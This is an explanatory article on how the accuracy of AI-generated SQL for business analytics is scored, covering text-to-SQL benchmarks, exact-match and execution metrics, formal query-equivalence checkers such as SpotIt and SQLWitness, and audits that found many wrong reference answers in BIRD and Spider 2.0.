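# How the accuracy of AI-generated business analytics code is measured

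## How a business question becomes code and the code gets a score

Most companies keep their records of orders, customers and payments in relational databases, which store data in tables. To get a figure from one, someone writes a query in SQL, the standard language for such databases, or a script in a general-purpose language such as Python. Language models can now write that code from a question in plain English. Researchers call the SQL version of this task text-to-SQL and measure progress on it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for which people have prepared reference answers.

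A crashed query is easy to spot, but one that runs and returns a plausible wrong number looks the same as a correct one, which makes accuracy hard to measure. The usual scores compare the generated code or its output with a single reference, and they sometimes pass these wrong queries and fail correct ones. Users care about semantic accuracy, the share of generated programs that answer what they meant to ask, whatever form the code takes. No formula computes this directly, so every score described below is a proxy for it.

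### From a question to a query

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, describe how a database professional turns a question into SQL by hand. In their example, a library wants the names of customers who checked out books in exactly three genres on Labor Day in 2023. The professional first identifies the entities, dates and conditions in the question, then searches the database for the matching tables, columns and stored values. Some matches are ambiguous, since "genres" could mean either of two columns, and Labor Day in 2023 fell on 4 September in the United States and on 1 May in China. The professional has to settle such points before writing the SQL, and even then several different queries may be correct.

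A language model works from the same ingredients. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, write the task as

$$Y = f(Q, D, K \mid \theta)$$

where Q is the question, D the database with its schema (the list of tables and columns), K any external knowledge that the question depends on, θ the model's parameters and Y the SQL that comes out. In a company, K is mostly business definitions, such as whether a refunded order counts as a sale. Some firms keep these in a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions outside the individual queries. OpenAI's *inside our in house data agent* describes a system that draws on column names and data types, notes by human annotators and institutional knowledge before it writes any SQL.

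K, the short notes explaining terms and stored values, makes a large difference. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 34.88% of questions correctly without the notes and 54.89% with them. Skilled humans improved about as much, from 72.37% to 92.96%.

A small example shows the pieces together. Suppose a shop's orders table has three rows for November:

| customer | month | status | amount |
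|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | November | paid | 100 |
| Ben | November | paid | 50 |
| Ana | November | refunded | 30 |

A manager asks: "How many customers bought something in November?" The phrase "how many customers" becomes a count of distinct names, and "in November" becomes a filter on the month. "Bought" is the awkward word. The shop's definition is that only paid orders count, which neither the question nor the column names would tell a newcomer. The resulting query is

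```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer)
FROM orders
WHERE month = 'November' AND status = 'paid';
```

and it returns 2. In Python, with the pandas library for handling tables, the same logic reads `orders.query("month == 'November' and status == 'paid'")["customer"].nunique()`, which also gives 2. When a benchmark stores a human-written query like the SQL above as its right answer, that query is the gold query.

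### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), one of three benchmarks that come up often in this field, contains 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct gold queries over 200 databases. Eleven computer science students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing them. In the main test setting, models faced databases absent from their training data, so they could not just memorise query patterns. The best model at the time scored 12.4% on exact match. The students left out vague questions, such as one asking for "the most popular class", because popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. This made the answers easier to score but the questions less like the ones managers ask.

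BIRD, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built in 2023, has 12,751 questions over 95 databases with 33.4 GB of data. Earlier collections used tidy tables with few rows, and BIRD was designed to be more realistic. In one of its databases, salaries are stored as text with "US$" in front, so a query has to strip the symbol before it can take an average. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for each question. If the two queries gave the same output, experts kept the better one as the gold query, and if not, they worked through the disagreement. Audits have since found many errors in the gold queries. GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD, and newer systems have long since passed it. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports 82% for the top of the BIRD leaderboard and scores in the mid-80s for general models such as Claude Fable 5. The company's own system reached 92.97% on a corrected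 set of BIRD questions by taking the majority answer from 16 attempts. That is 0.01 percentage points above the human score of 92.96%, but the humans were tested on different questions.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to office work than earlier benchmarks. Its 632 tasks come from enterprise use, on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its gold queries average about 148 tokens, compared with 31 in BIRD. In the full version, an agent edits SQL and Python files inside a project, runs them, checks the results and tries again. Its final answer may be text, a table or a whole database. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the tasks. The maintainers have since retired that version, but XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site still has a leaderboard for 547 SQL-only tasks, where an o1-preview agent scores 23.58 and the top entry scores 90.31.

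*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing benchmarks increasingly saturated and contaminated, meaning that scores are near the ceiling and that models may have seen the answers in training. It adds that real company data sits in many systems with inconsistent records, and that some key facts are in free text, beyond the reach of SQL alone. High scores also make scoring errors matter more, because a rule that misjudges a few queries in a hundred can decide which system ranks first when systems are a point or two apart near 90%. The same rule hardly mattered when the best systems got 12% right.

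### Matching the text, the clauses or the output

Here are three queries that a model might write for the manager's question.

```sql
-- Query A
SELECT COUNT(customer)
FROM (SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders
      WHERE month = 'November' AND status = 'paid') AS buyers;

-- Query B
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE month = 'November' AND status = 'paid';

-- Query C
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer), SUM(amount)
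FROM orders
WHERE month = 'November' AND status = 'paid';
```

Query A uses the same logic as the gold query but lists the distinct customers in a subquery before counting them. Query B counts paid orders instead of customers. Query C returns the right count and adds the total amount, 150, in a second column.

The oldest way of scoring them is to compare the code itself. Exact match passes a generated query only if its text, after some tidying, is the same as the gold query's:

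$$EM = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{norm}(\hat{Q}_i) = \text{norm}(Q_i)\right]$$

N is the number of questions, Q̂ is the generated query, Q is the gold query, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they differ. The tidying step, "norm", varies between benchmarks. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) converts everything to lower case, standardises the spacing, renames aliases and sorts the selected columns. Query A still fails after these changes, although it gives the same answer as the gold query on any version of the table. Scoring a correct program as wrong is called a false rejection or, in many papers, a false negative.

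Clause-level matching, which Yu and colleagues call component matching, is more forgiving. It splits each query into its clauses (SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY and so on) and treats the contents of each clause as an unordered set, so that swapping two conditions around an AND does no harm. As Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, describe the measure, each clause then gets an F1 score,

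$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where P, precision, is the share of the generated items that also occur in the gold clause, and R, recall, is the share of the gold items that the model produced. Query C's SELECT clause has two items, one of them in the gold query, so P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. Its WHERE clause scores 1.

Partial credit can rank an incorrect query above a correct one. Query B is wrong only in its SELECT clause, so it gets credit for its WHERE clause. Query A is correct but keeps its conditions in the inner query, so a comparison of the outer clauses finds no WHERE and scores it lower. Spider's exact match requires every clause to agree as a set, so it also rejects query A. It ignores constants, because Yu and colleagues did not require models to predict values, so a query that counted customers with *refunded* orders would pass.

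Execution accuracy leaves the code aside and compares outputs. The scorer runs both queries on a test database and passes the generated one if the results are identical:

$$EX = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V_i = \hat{V}_i\right]$$

with V the gold query's output and V̂ the generated query's. Query A returns 2 and passes, as it should. The practical gain over exact match is large. Mishra and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 550 questions about enterprise-style Oracle databases at three levels of complexity. Of the queries that ran, between 57% and 80% returned the gold rows, depending on the level, while exact match stayed below 7% at every level. A score that low mostly measures whether a model happens to phrase SQL the way an annotator did.

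But query B also returns 2, because Ana and Ben each have one paid order, so it passes. This is a false acceptance, a wrong program scored as right (many papers call it a false positive). If Ana had one more paid order, query B would return 3 while the gold query still returned 2, which would expose the error. A query that left out the refund rule and counted every November customer would also pass on these rows. In 2018, Yu and colleagues warned that exact match produces false negatives and execution accuracy produces false positives, and suggested using the two together. Using both doesn't separate query A from query B, because exact match rejects both and execution accuracy accepts both, so a reader can't tell from the scores which one to believe.

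False acceptance also happens in practice. Thinking Machines reports a training question about how much a customer spends on average on book orders. The generated query averaged the prices of single items, while the gold query averaged order totals, and the results matched because every order in the database had exactly one item. In a pilot training run, 32.8% of the queries that earned a reward by matching the gold output were not fully equivalent to the gold query, according to a program that checks equivalence. This figure is not the error rate of published benchmark scores, because it comes from a model in training that was rewarded only for matching outputs. Also, a query that differs from the gold query can still answer the question correctly if the gold query is wrong.

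Query C is the debatable one. A strict comparison rejects it because it returns two columns and the gold output has one. Lei and colleagues would call that a false rejection. Some questions don't specify which columns to return, so their scoring scripts check only the essential ones. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, counts an extra column as a wrong answer, arguing that whoever reads the wrong column gets the wrong business number. Both positions seem reasonable, depending on who or what uses the output. A manager looking at "2, 150" can probably work out which figure answers the question, but a dashboard that always takes the last column cannot.

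The choice affects many queries. *AskWise* (2026) sampled 100 generated queries that ran but did not match a reference, and had a model label the differences. The most common difference was in the output columns, which affected 46 queries. Some of those 46 may have had other faults too, since 32 of the 100 queries received more than one label.

| Query | Output | Answers the question? | Exact match | Execution accuracy |
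|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: subquery | 2 | yes | fail | pass |
| B: counts orders | 2 | no | fail | pass |
| C: extra column | 2, 150 | yes, with an extra figure | fail | fail if strict |

### Agreement with experts

Researchers check how reliable a score is by comparing it with the judgments of people who know the data. They do the same for model judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether another model's output is correct. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which the score or model judge agrees with the people, but this can be very misleading when most of the queries are correct.

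Take 100 queries of which experts consider 90 right and 10 wrong, and a judge that passes everything without looking. It agrees with the experts on 90 queries out of 100, and it has not caught a single error. Cohen's kappa exists to expose this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives it as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that chance alone would produce. The top of the fraction is how far the raters got beyond chance, and the bottom is how far they could have got. For two raters with two possible verdicts, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* shows how to find p_e: multiply the shares of cases that each rater passes, multiply the shares that each fails, and add the two products. The experts pass 0.9 and the judge passes 1.0, which gives 0.9. They fail 0.1 and 0, which gives nothing.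 So p_e is 0.9, exactly the observed agreement, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0$$

A second judge, which does examine the queries, catches 8 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly fails 8 of the 90 right ones. Its raw agreement with the experts is also 90%, so that measure doesn't distinguish it from the first judge. It passes 84 queries in all, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772 and kappa is about 0.56.

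### What a wrong number costs

Kappa still counts every disagreement equally, whether the judge passed a wrong query or failed a right one. Execution accuracy similarly gives a score of 0 to both a query that crashes and a query that returns a wrong number, though the two affect a business very differently. Lee calls the crash "obvious and cheap" because the user sees an error message and tries again or asks an analyst. The wrong number goes onto a dashboard with no sign of a fault. Suppose someone reuses query B with the month changed to December, when Ana has two paid orders and Ben has one. The query returns 3 instead of 2, and whoever plans the next campaign around that figure has no reason to check it.

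*TrustSQL* (2024) turned this asymmetry into a score. A system gets 1 point for a correct answer or for declining a question that the database cannot answer, and 0 for declining an answerable question. A wrong answer subtracts a penalty, λ, so when λ is 10, one mistake cancels ten correct answers. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to hospital data with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The penalty determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If an answer to an answerable question has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. This exceeds the 0 for declining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50%, 80% and 90% for the three penalties. The choice of penalty is a judgement about how much is at stake, and a company would have to set its own.

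## Theory and formal checks of whether two queries are equivalent

Adding the row (Ana, November, paid, 20) to the shop's orders table makes query B return 3, because it counts orders instead of customers, while the gold query still returns 2. The four-row table is a counterexample database, a set of rows on which two queries give different outputs. A single counterexample proves that the queries are not equivalent, no matter how many other tables they agree on.

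Two queries are equivalent if they return the same output on every possible database:

$$q_1 \equiv q_2 \iff q_1(w) = q_2(w) \text{ for every database } w$$

Here w covers all the data the schema allows, including data the company doesn't have yet. Query A, the version with a subquery, is equivalent to the gold query. There are infinitely many possible orders tables, so proving this requires reasoning about what the queries do, and running them can't be enough.

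### Why no program can always decide

The argument is easy for query A and the gold query, but no program can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable. A program can check possible databases from the smallest upwards, and if the two queries return different results on some database, it will eventually find one. If the queries are equivalent, the search runs forever and never confirms that they are.

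A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no method can always determine whether two queries are equivalent. A table can record a computer program's run, with rows showing what was in memory at each step. A query can then return a row only if the table holds a complete, valid run that stops. This query is equivalent to one that never returns anything exactly when the program never stops, so a perfect equivalence checker could determine whether any program stops. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can do that.

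Tools therefore give up part of the guarantee. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of verifier. A "sound" verifier reports that two queries are equivalent only if they are equivalent on every database, but it fails to prove some equivalent pairs and usually can't produce a counterexample. A "complete" verifier gives a counterexample whenever it reports that two queries are not equivalent, but when it reports that they are equivalent, the result holds only for databases up to some size. Benchmark scoring has mostly used the complete kind, since the aim is to catch wrong queries that were scored as correct, and a person can inspect a counterexample.

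### Sets, bags and lists

The definition also depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose the manager wants the names of November's customers instead of their number. On the four-row table, a query without `DISTINCT` returns Ana, Ben and Ana, while a query with it returns Ana and Ben. These outputs are the same under set semantics, which considers only whether a row is present. Bag semantics also counts how often each row occurs, so the outputs differ. List semantics adds the order of the rows.

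| First output | Second output | As sets | As bags | As lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Ana | Ana, Ben | same | different | different |
| Ana, Ben | Ben, Ana | same | same | different |

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOTIT* that BIRD's official scorer compares sets. A list with repeated names therefore passes, and adding more test databases would not change that. This leniency applies only to the final output. If the repeated rows go into a count or a sum inside the query, as in query B, the number changes, which counts as a difference under all three definitions. Ignoring repeats is harmless for someone reading a list of names, but a spreadsheet that counts the list's rows will give the wrong total.

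List semantics has the opposite fault of being too strict, because a database may return rows in any order when the query doesn't specify one. *ABISS* (2026), which evaluates text-to-SQL systems through interaction with agents, compares bags and checks order only where the gold query has an `ORDER BY`. Even with `ORDER BY`, rows that tie on the sorting column may come in any order. ParSEval, a tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues, lets users switch between set and bag semantics and see which verdicts change.

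The choice also affects how large a counterexample has to be. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) gives two queries that list the names of a shop's VIP customers. One returns each name once, and the other returns a name once for every VIP customer who has it. Compared as bags, their results differ only when two VIP customers share a name, so they agree on every one-row table. A checker that tested only one-row tables would pass them as equivalent.

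### Test databases built to expose small mistakes

The first systematic remedy for false acceptance in text-to-SQL was to test queries on more databases, chosen carefully. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) built a small collection of databases for each gold query and passed a generated query only if its output matched the gold query's on all of them. They aimed to approximate what they call semantic accuracy, meaning equivalence to the gold query, which is narrower than answering what the user meant.

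Zhong and colleagues first make "neighbours" of the gold query, each with one small change, such as a number raised by one, an altered piece of text, a different comparison or column name, or a missing part. One neighbour of the shop's gold query would lack `DISTINCT`. Telling it apart from the original requires a database with a customer who has two paid orders in November, and that database also exposes query B. The researchers reasoned that databases able to expose all these small edits would probably expose a model's mistakes too.

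A program generates the databases at random. It fills each table after the tables it refers to, so that every purchase, for example, belongs to a customer who exists. It draws numbers and strings at random, but mixes in the constants from the gold query and values close to them. If the query asks for people aged 34 or over, the table is then likely to contain someone aged exactly 34, which a purely random draw would almost never produce. The program keeps a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database kept so far could separate.

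For Spider, Zhong and colleagues made an average of 94 neighbours per gold query and drew 1,000 random databases for each schema, which took about a week on 16 processors. A single database left 5% of the neighbours undetected, and the full set left less than 1%. They then scored 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard. Compared with the test suites, Spider's exact match had a false rejection rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case. They checked by hand 100 queries on which the two scores disagreed, and the test suite was right every time. This is good evidence for the test suites, but Spider's exact match ignores constants, so for a fair comparison they gave each generated query the gold query's constants. The 100 cases therefore provide little evidence about how well the test suites catch wrong dates or thresholds.

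Passing the suite still doesn't prove equivalence, because a model can make a mistake unlike any of the edits written in advance to generate the neighbours. Queries with many filters are a particular problem. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) notes that they tend to return nothing on random data, or zero if they compute a total, so two different queries can give the same result. To avoid this, it first looks for a database on which the gold query returns something. Some neighbours passed the suite because they were equivalent to the gold query. For example, "more than 1" row and "not 1" row select the same groups, since every group has at least one row. Another passed because the gold query mistakenly asked for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, a range that contains no numbers, so lowering the upper limit made no difference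 on any database.

### How a solver looks for a counterexample

SpotIt, a tool by Klopfenstein and colleagues, replaces the random draws with a systematic search. It extends a checker that *VeriEQL* (2024) introduced, and it tests for bounded equivalence, which means that the two queries return the same results on every database with at most K rows in each table. A computer can determine this for many queries.

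The example uses a table R with an id and a date of birth. One query selects ids greater than 1, and the other selects ids greater than 2. The check below sets K to 1.

SpotIt first creates one symbolic row, whose id x₁ and date x₂ are unknowns instead of data. Each query can return at most one row, so SpotIt also creates an unknown output row t₂, with value x₃, for the first query and t₃, with value x₄, for the second.

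Next it translates each query into a logical condition. For the first query this is

$$\Phi_{Q_1} = \big(x_1 > 1 \to (x_3 = x_1 \land \neg \mathrm{Del}(t_2))\big) \land \big(x_1 \le 1 \to \mathrm{Del}(t_2)\big)$$

where Del(t₂) means that the output row does not exist. In words, if the id is above 1, the output contains that id, and if not, the output is empty. The condition for the second query, Φ_Q₂, has the same form with 2 as the threshold. SpotIt then adds the requirement that the outputs differ:

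$$\Phi_{Q_1} \land \Phi_{Q_2} \land (t_2 \neq t_3)$$

It passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that tries either to find values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or to prove that none exist. Here x₁ = 2 satisfies the formula, because the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing. If the second query had asked for ids of *at least* 2, no whole number would satisfy it, and the solver would prove that the queries agree on every one-row table, which random testing can't do.

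If the solver finds no counterexample with one row, SpotIt tries two, and so on up to K, which Klopfenstein and colleagues set to 5. SpotIt also adds the schema's rules, such as unique order numbers, to the formula as conditions, and these can change the result. For query B and the shop's gold query, one row is enough if the schema allows a paid November order with no customer name, because `COUNT(*)` counts that order and `COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` skips the missing name. If every order must have a name, the smallest counterexample has two rows, both paid orders by the same person.

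The last step is to run both queries on the proposed database in a real engine, SQLite. A counterexample can fail here because the formula may describe some operations only roughly, or because some queries have no single correct output. If two posts tie for most viewed and the query asks for one, SQLite may return a different post from the one the solver selected. SQLite confirmed between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples, depending on the text-to-SQL method. When the checker runs out of time or meets an operation it can't translate, it reports no counterexample and the generated query still passes, so scores after SpotIt can include false acceptances.

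### What SpotIt found

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL methods generated for the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran SpotIt on every query that passed the official test. They also tried each counterexample on the other methods' queries for the same question, which they call cross-checking.

| Method | Official score, % | Official rank | Score after SpotIt with cross-checking, % | New rank |
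|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32 | 1 | 57.82 | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 2 | 59.13 | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 3 | 55.02 | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 4 | 59.00 | 2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.17 | 5 | 57.95 | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 6 | 55.80 | 5 |

The other four methods kept their ranks. Across all ten, scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 with cross-checking. CSC-32B's drop came from 207 queries that matched the gold output on BIRD's data but not on some other data. Finding a counterexample took under 4 seconds on average for every method, and raising K above 3 added few new ones. The original VeriEQL could translate about 85% of the query pairs, and the extended version could translate 93% to 97%, mainly because it represents text and dates more precisely. For instance, it stores a date as a year, a month and a day, with the leap-year rule as a condition.

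Undetected model errors explain only part of the 13-point fall. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected the counterexamples for a random 50 of CSC-32B's queries. The generated query was at fault in only 26% of them. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the gold query was wrong in more than half. If the 26% holds for all 207 disagreements, about 54 generated queries were wrong, or 3.5% of the 1,533 questions. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be from 2% to over 5%.

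One faulty gold query was meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The annotator wrote the filter as `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, apparently to exclude both "-" and "+-". SQLite treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is false, so the query excludes only "-". The generated query excluded both values. Both queries returned the same date of birth on BIRD's data, but SpotIt showed that the queries differ, using a single patient whose result was "+-".

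Errors like this explain many of the cases where every method disagreed with the gold query. On 36 questions, all ten methods passed the official test but failed SpotIt. The gold query was faulty in 31 of those cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the generated queries were wrong in 2. When all ten methods disagreed with the gold query, this was a better sign of a faulty gold query than of a hard question, although the methods may share training data and tendencies.

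The ambiguous cases are closest to everyday analytics. One question asks how many male patients had a certain diagnosis after an examination between 1995 and 1997. One query counts patients and the other counts examinations, which is also how the shop's gold query and query B differ. Klopfenstein and colleagues accept both readings, since a hospital might want either number. Another of their ambiguous pairs differs only in the word `DISTINCT`, and in the counterexample one query returns a row once while the other returns it twice. They define equivalence by comparing results as sets, which ignores duplicates, so that pair should have counted as equivalent. Some of the counted disagreements may therefore come from duplicates alone.

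SpotIt could check a smaller share of harder queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tested OmniSQL, one of the ten methods, and GPT-5 on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. SpotIt could translate only 28 of OmniSQL's 46 passing queries (60.9%) and 29 of GPT-5's 57 (50.9%). It found that 16 of those 28 and 8 of those 29 were not equivalent to the gold query, which lowered OmniSQL's score from 34.1% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 42.2% to 36.3%. The failure rates among the queries it could check are much higher than the drops in score suggest, though they are based on very few queries.

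Window functions appeared in 52.6% of the queries that SpotIt couldn't translate. These functions compute a value for each row from related rows, such as a product's sales rank or the change since the previous month. Analysts use them often, so this gap limits SpotIt's usefulness for checking business queries.

### Newer checkers from 2026

A common objection to this method is that a solver will build counterexamples from any data the schema permits, however absurd. One SpotIt counterexample depends on one football team having no recorded playing speed and another having a speed of minus 2. The generated query took an ordinary average, which skips missing values, while the gold query divided the total by the number of rows. No speed is missing in BIRD's data, so this difference would not affect the result there.

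*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) tried to exclude such cases by learning rules from the benchmark's data, for example that a column has no missing values or always contains one of a few categories. A program proposed 6,264 rules, and a language model reduced them to 1,916 that seemed likely to hold beyond the test data. CSC-32B scored 63.43% with these rules in the formula, ranking second, and 60.10% without them. The 2025 paper gives a slightly lower score, 58.80%, for the configuration without rules. With the rules, the drop from the official score shrank to between 6.1 and 8.8 points across the ten methods.

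The learned rules can also hide real errors. One question asks for districts where average income is above 8,000 and at most 9,000, but the gold query wrongly includes 8,000. The incomes in BIRD's data start at 8,110, so a rule copied from the data would have hidden the error. The language model relaxed that rule, and the checker found the difference. Rules learned from a company's data carry the same risk, because a column without missing values today may have some after the next system migration.

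Ding and colleagues worked on coverage and speed. Their checker, SQLution, treats a query as a function f(t) that gives the number of times a row t appears in the output. Suppose one query lists hotels with fewer than four stars and then appends the hotels that cost less than 500, and another query lists only the first group. Their functions are

$$f_1(t) = \mathrm{hotel}(t)\,[\mathrm{star} < 4] + \mathrm{hotel}(t)\,[\mathrm{price} < 500]$$

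$$f_2(t) = \mathrm{hotel}(t)\,[\mathrm{star} < 4]$$

where hotel(t) is the number of times the row occurs in the table and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. A three-star hotel at 400 gives 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the queries differ. The solver has to compare only two whole numbers, where earlier tools had to match up two lists of rows.

SQLution was tested on 271 pairs from Spider, each made up of a model's query and a gold query that was not equivalent to it. With up to four distinct rows per table, it separated 269 of the pairs, meaning it found data on which the two queries return different results. It separated the other two with a limit of ten rows. Polygon, an earlier checker, separated 140, and VeriEQL without SpotIt's extensions separated 81. SQLution still can't handle window functions.

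SQLWitness, the tool presented in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026), avoids that obstacle by not using formulas. It generates small random databases and runs both queries on the actual database engine, so it can test any query the engine can run. It starts each column with two ordinary values and a missing value, then adds the constants from the two queries and their neighbouring values. It also tracks whether each filter has come out true, false and unknown, and stops after 19 consecutive rounds with nothing new. It processed all 26,665 query pairs in the evaluation, averaging 0.12 seconds each.

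Whether two queries are equivalent can depend on the database product, and running the real engine also catches these differences. In An and Rigger's paper, one query computes the average age of two employees, aged 20 and 21, with `AVG`, and another divides the sum by the count. In SQLite the first returns 20.5 and the second returns 20, because dividing two whole numbers drops the fraction. Both return 20.5 in MySQL and 20 in SQL Server. They also found that VeriEQL accepted some obviously different pairs as equivalent without warning, such as a query that filters on one name and the same query with a second condition added using `OR`.

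SQLWitness can't prove that two queries are equivalent, and it fails to detect some pairs that aren't. Of 1,111 pairs that at least one of three tools had shown to be non-equivalent, it caught 923 in all ten of its runs and missed 50 in every run. In one pair it missed, one query sorted places by longitude and the other by the absolute value of longitude. SQLWitness never generated a negative number, so it found no difference. An and Rigger suggest using it as a fast first check before a solver.

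Even so, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that two queries are equivalent. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that in one of VeriEQL's own test collections, a fifth of the pairs the tool had marked as "checked" were not equivalent, and two of them needed counterexamples with over a thousand rows. Business queries could also need large counterexamples. "Customers with more than 1,000 orders" and "customers with at least 1,000 orders" differ only if someone has exactly 1,000, so a search that stops at five rows per table would miss the difference.

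For simpler queries, the same paper works out how far a search has to go. If two queries only join tables and match values, with or without removing duplicates, and they are not equivalent, then they already differ on some database with at most

$$2^{w}\,|Q|$$

rows. Here |Q| is the number of times the query uses a table, and w is the number of columns it reads whose different values add repeated rows to the output. For the VIP customers both are 1, so two rows are enough. A search that reaches this limit without finding a counterexample has proved equivalence. The result extends to some queries with comparisons, but most business reports also use sums, rankings and running totals, which it doesn't cover. *Logos* (2026) tries for full proofs on a wider range of queries, including those in which row order matters, and its evaluation allowed each tool up to four hours per pair.

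Developers have also begun to use these checkers outside benchmark scoring. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) runs VeriEQL during training on queries whose output already matches the gold output, and limits each check to two rows per table and 30 seconds. *VeriPIE* (2026) uses SpotIt+ to help choose among several candidate queries for the same question. This works without a gold query, which companies usually don't have, but the candidates may all share a mistake.

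A wrong gold query creates the same problem. If the annotator and the model both forget that refunded orders don't count, a checker can correctly prove their queries equivalent, and the manager still gets the wrong number, because the proof compares the queries only with each other and not with the business's refund rule. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests, in which the policies are written out, do not establish the authoritative accounting treatment.

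## Audits of the reference answers in benchmarks

Klopfenstein and colleagues found wrong gold queries by accident while using SpotIt to check generated queries. Other researchers have looked for wrong gold queries directly by checking the stored answers to benchmark examples one by one.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection from BIRD's development set, the part with public answers that researchers use for their own tests. Spider 2.0-Snow is the version of Spider 2.0 in which all 547 tasks run on Snowflake, a commercial cloud database. Only 121 of those tasks had public gold queries. Each example consists of a question, its notes and its gold query, and a fault in any of the three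 counts as an error. BIRD's rule that two annotators write each query independently did not prevent these errors, because it exposes a mistake only when one annotator makes it and the other doesn't.

### How the audit worked

An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each example first. It could run up to 30 rounds of database queries before writing a report. On BIRD, it averaged about five rounds and cost $0.44 per example.

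One BIRD question asks what percentage of game cards without a power value are in French. The agent found 31,053 cards without a power value. Joining them to the table of translations produced 128,569 rows, because a card can appear in that table once for each language. The join changes the grain (what one row stands for) from a card to a card in one language. The gold query divides the French rows by all the joined rows and returns 12.97%. When the agent counted each card once, it found that 14,892 of the 31,053 cards, or 47.96%, have a French version.

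Human experts made the final decisions. Two of the four researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged, looking up facts and running their own queries, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. They confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 flags in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of its 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow. Then they looked for the same faults in other examples from the same databases. They also added 161 BIRD errors from an earlier audit by SQL experts at Arcwise.

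The agent and Arcwise had 138 errors in common. Together they found 251 of the 263, and the search by hand added 12. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. If the two searches were independent, the agent would have found the same share of all errors as it did of Arcwise's, which was 138 out of 161. The agent found 228 errors, so the total would be 228 ÷ (138/161), or about 266, which is close to 263. But both searches probably caught the obvious errors and missed some of the same subtle ones, so the true total could be higher.

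### Four kinds of error

Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four kinds. One example can have several.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Gold query doesn't follow the question's logic | 77 | 37 |
| Gold query misreads the tables or the data | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or unstated output format | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 | 76 |

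The gold query for a weather question in Spider 2.0-Snow uses the wrong location. The question is about the area within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for creating a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators put the latitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

The error in the card query comes from misreading the data, the most common kind of error in both benchmarks. Four gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow have the same fault, a join or similar operation that inflates the number of rows.

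One BIRD question has an incorrect gold query because the annotator misunderstood the subject. The question asks which state special school has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the annotator's note equates those grades with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The query therefore ranks the schools by the wrong enrolment figure.

Seven gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow strip quotation marks from the output, although the questions don't mention this. A system that leaves the marks in will fail even if everything else is right.

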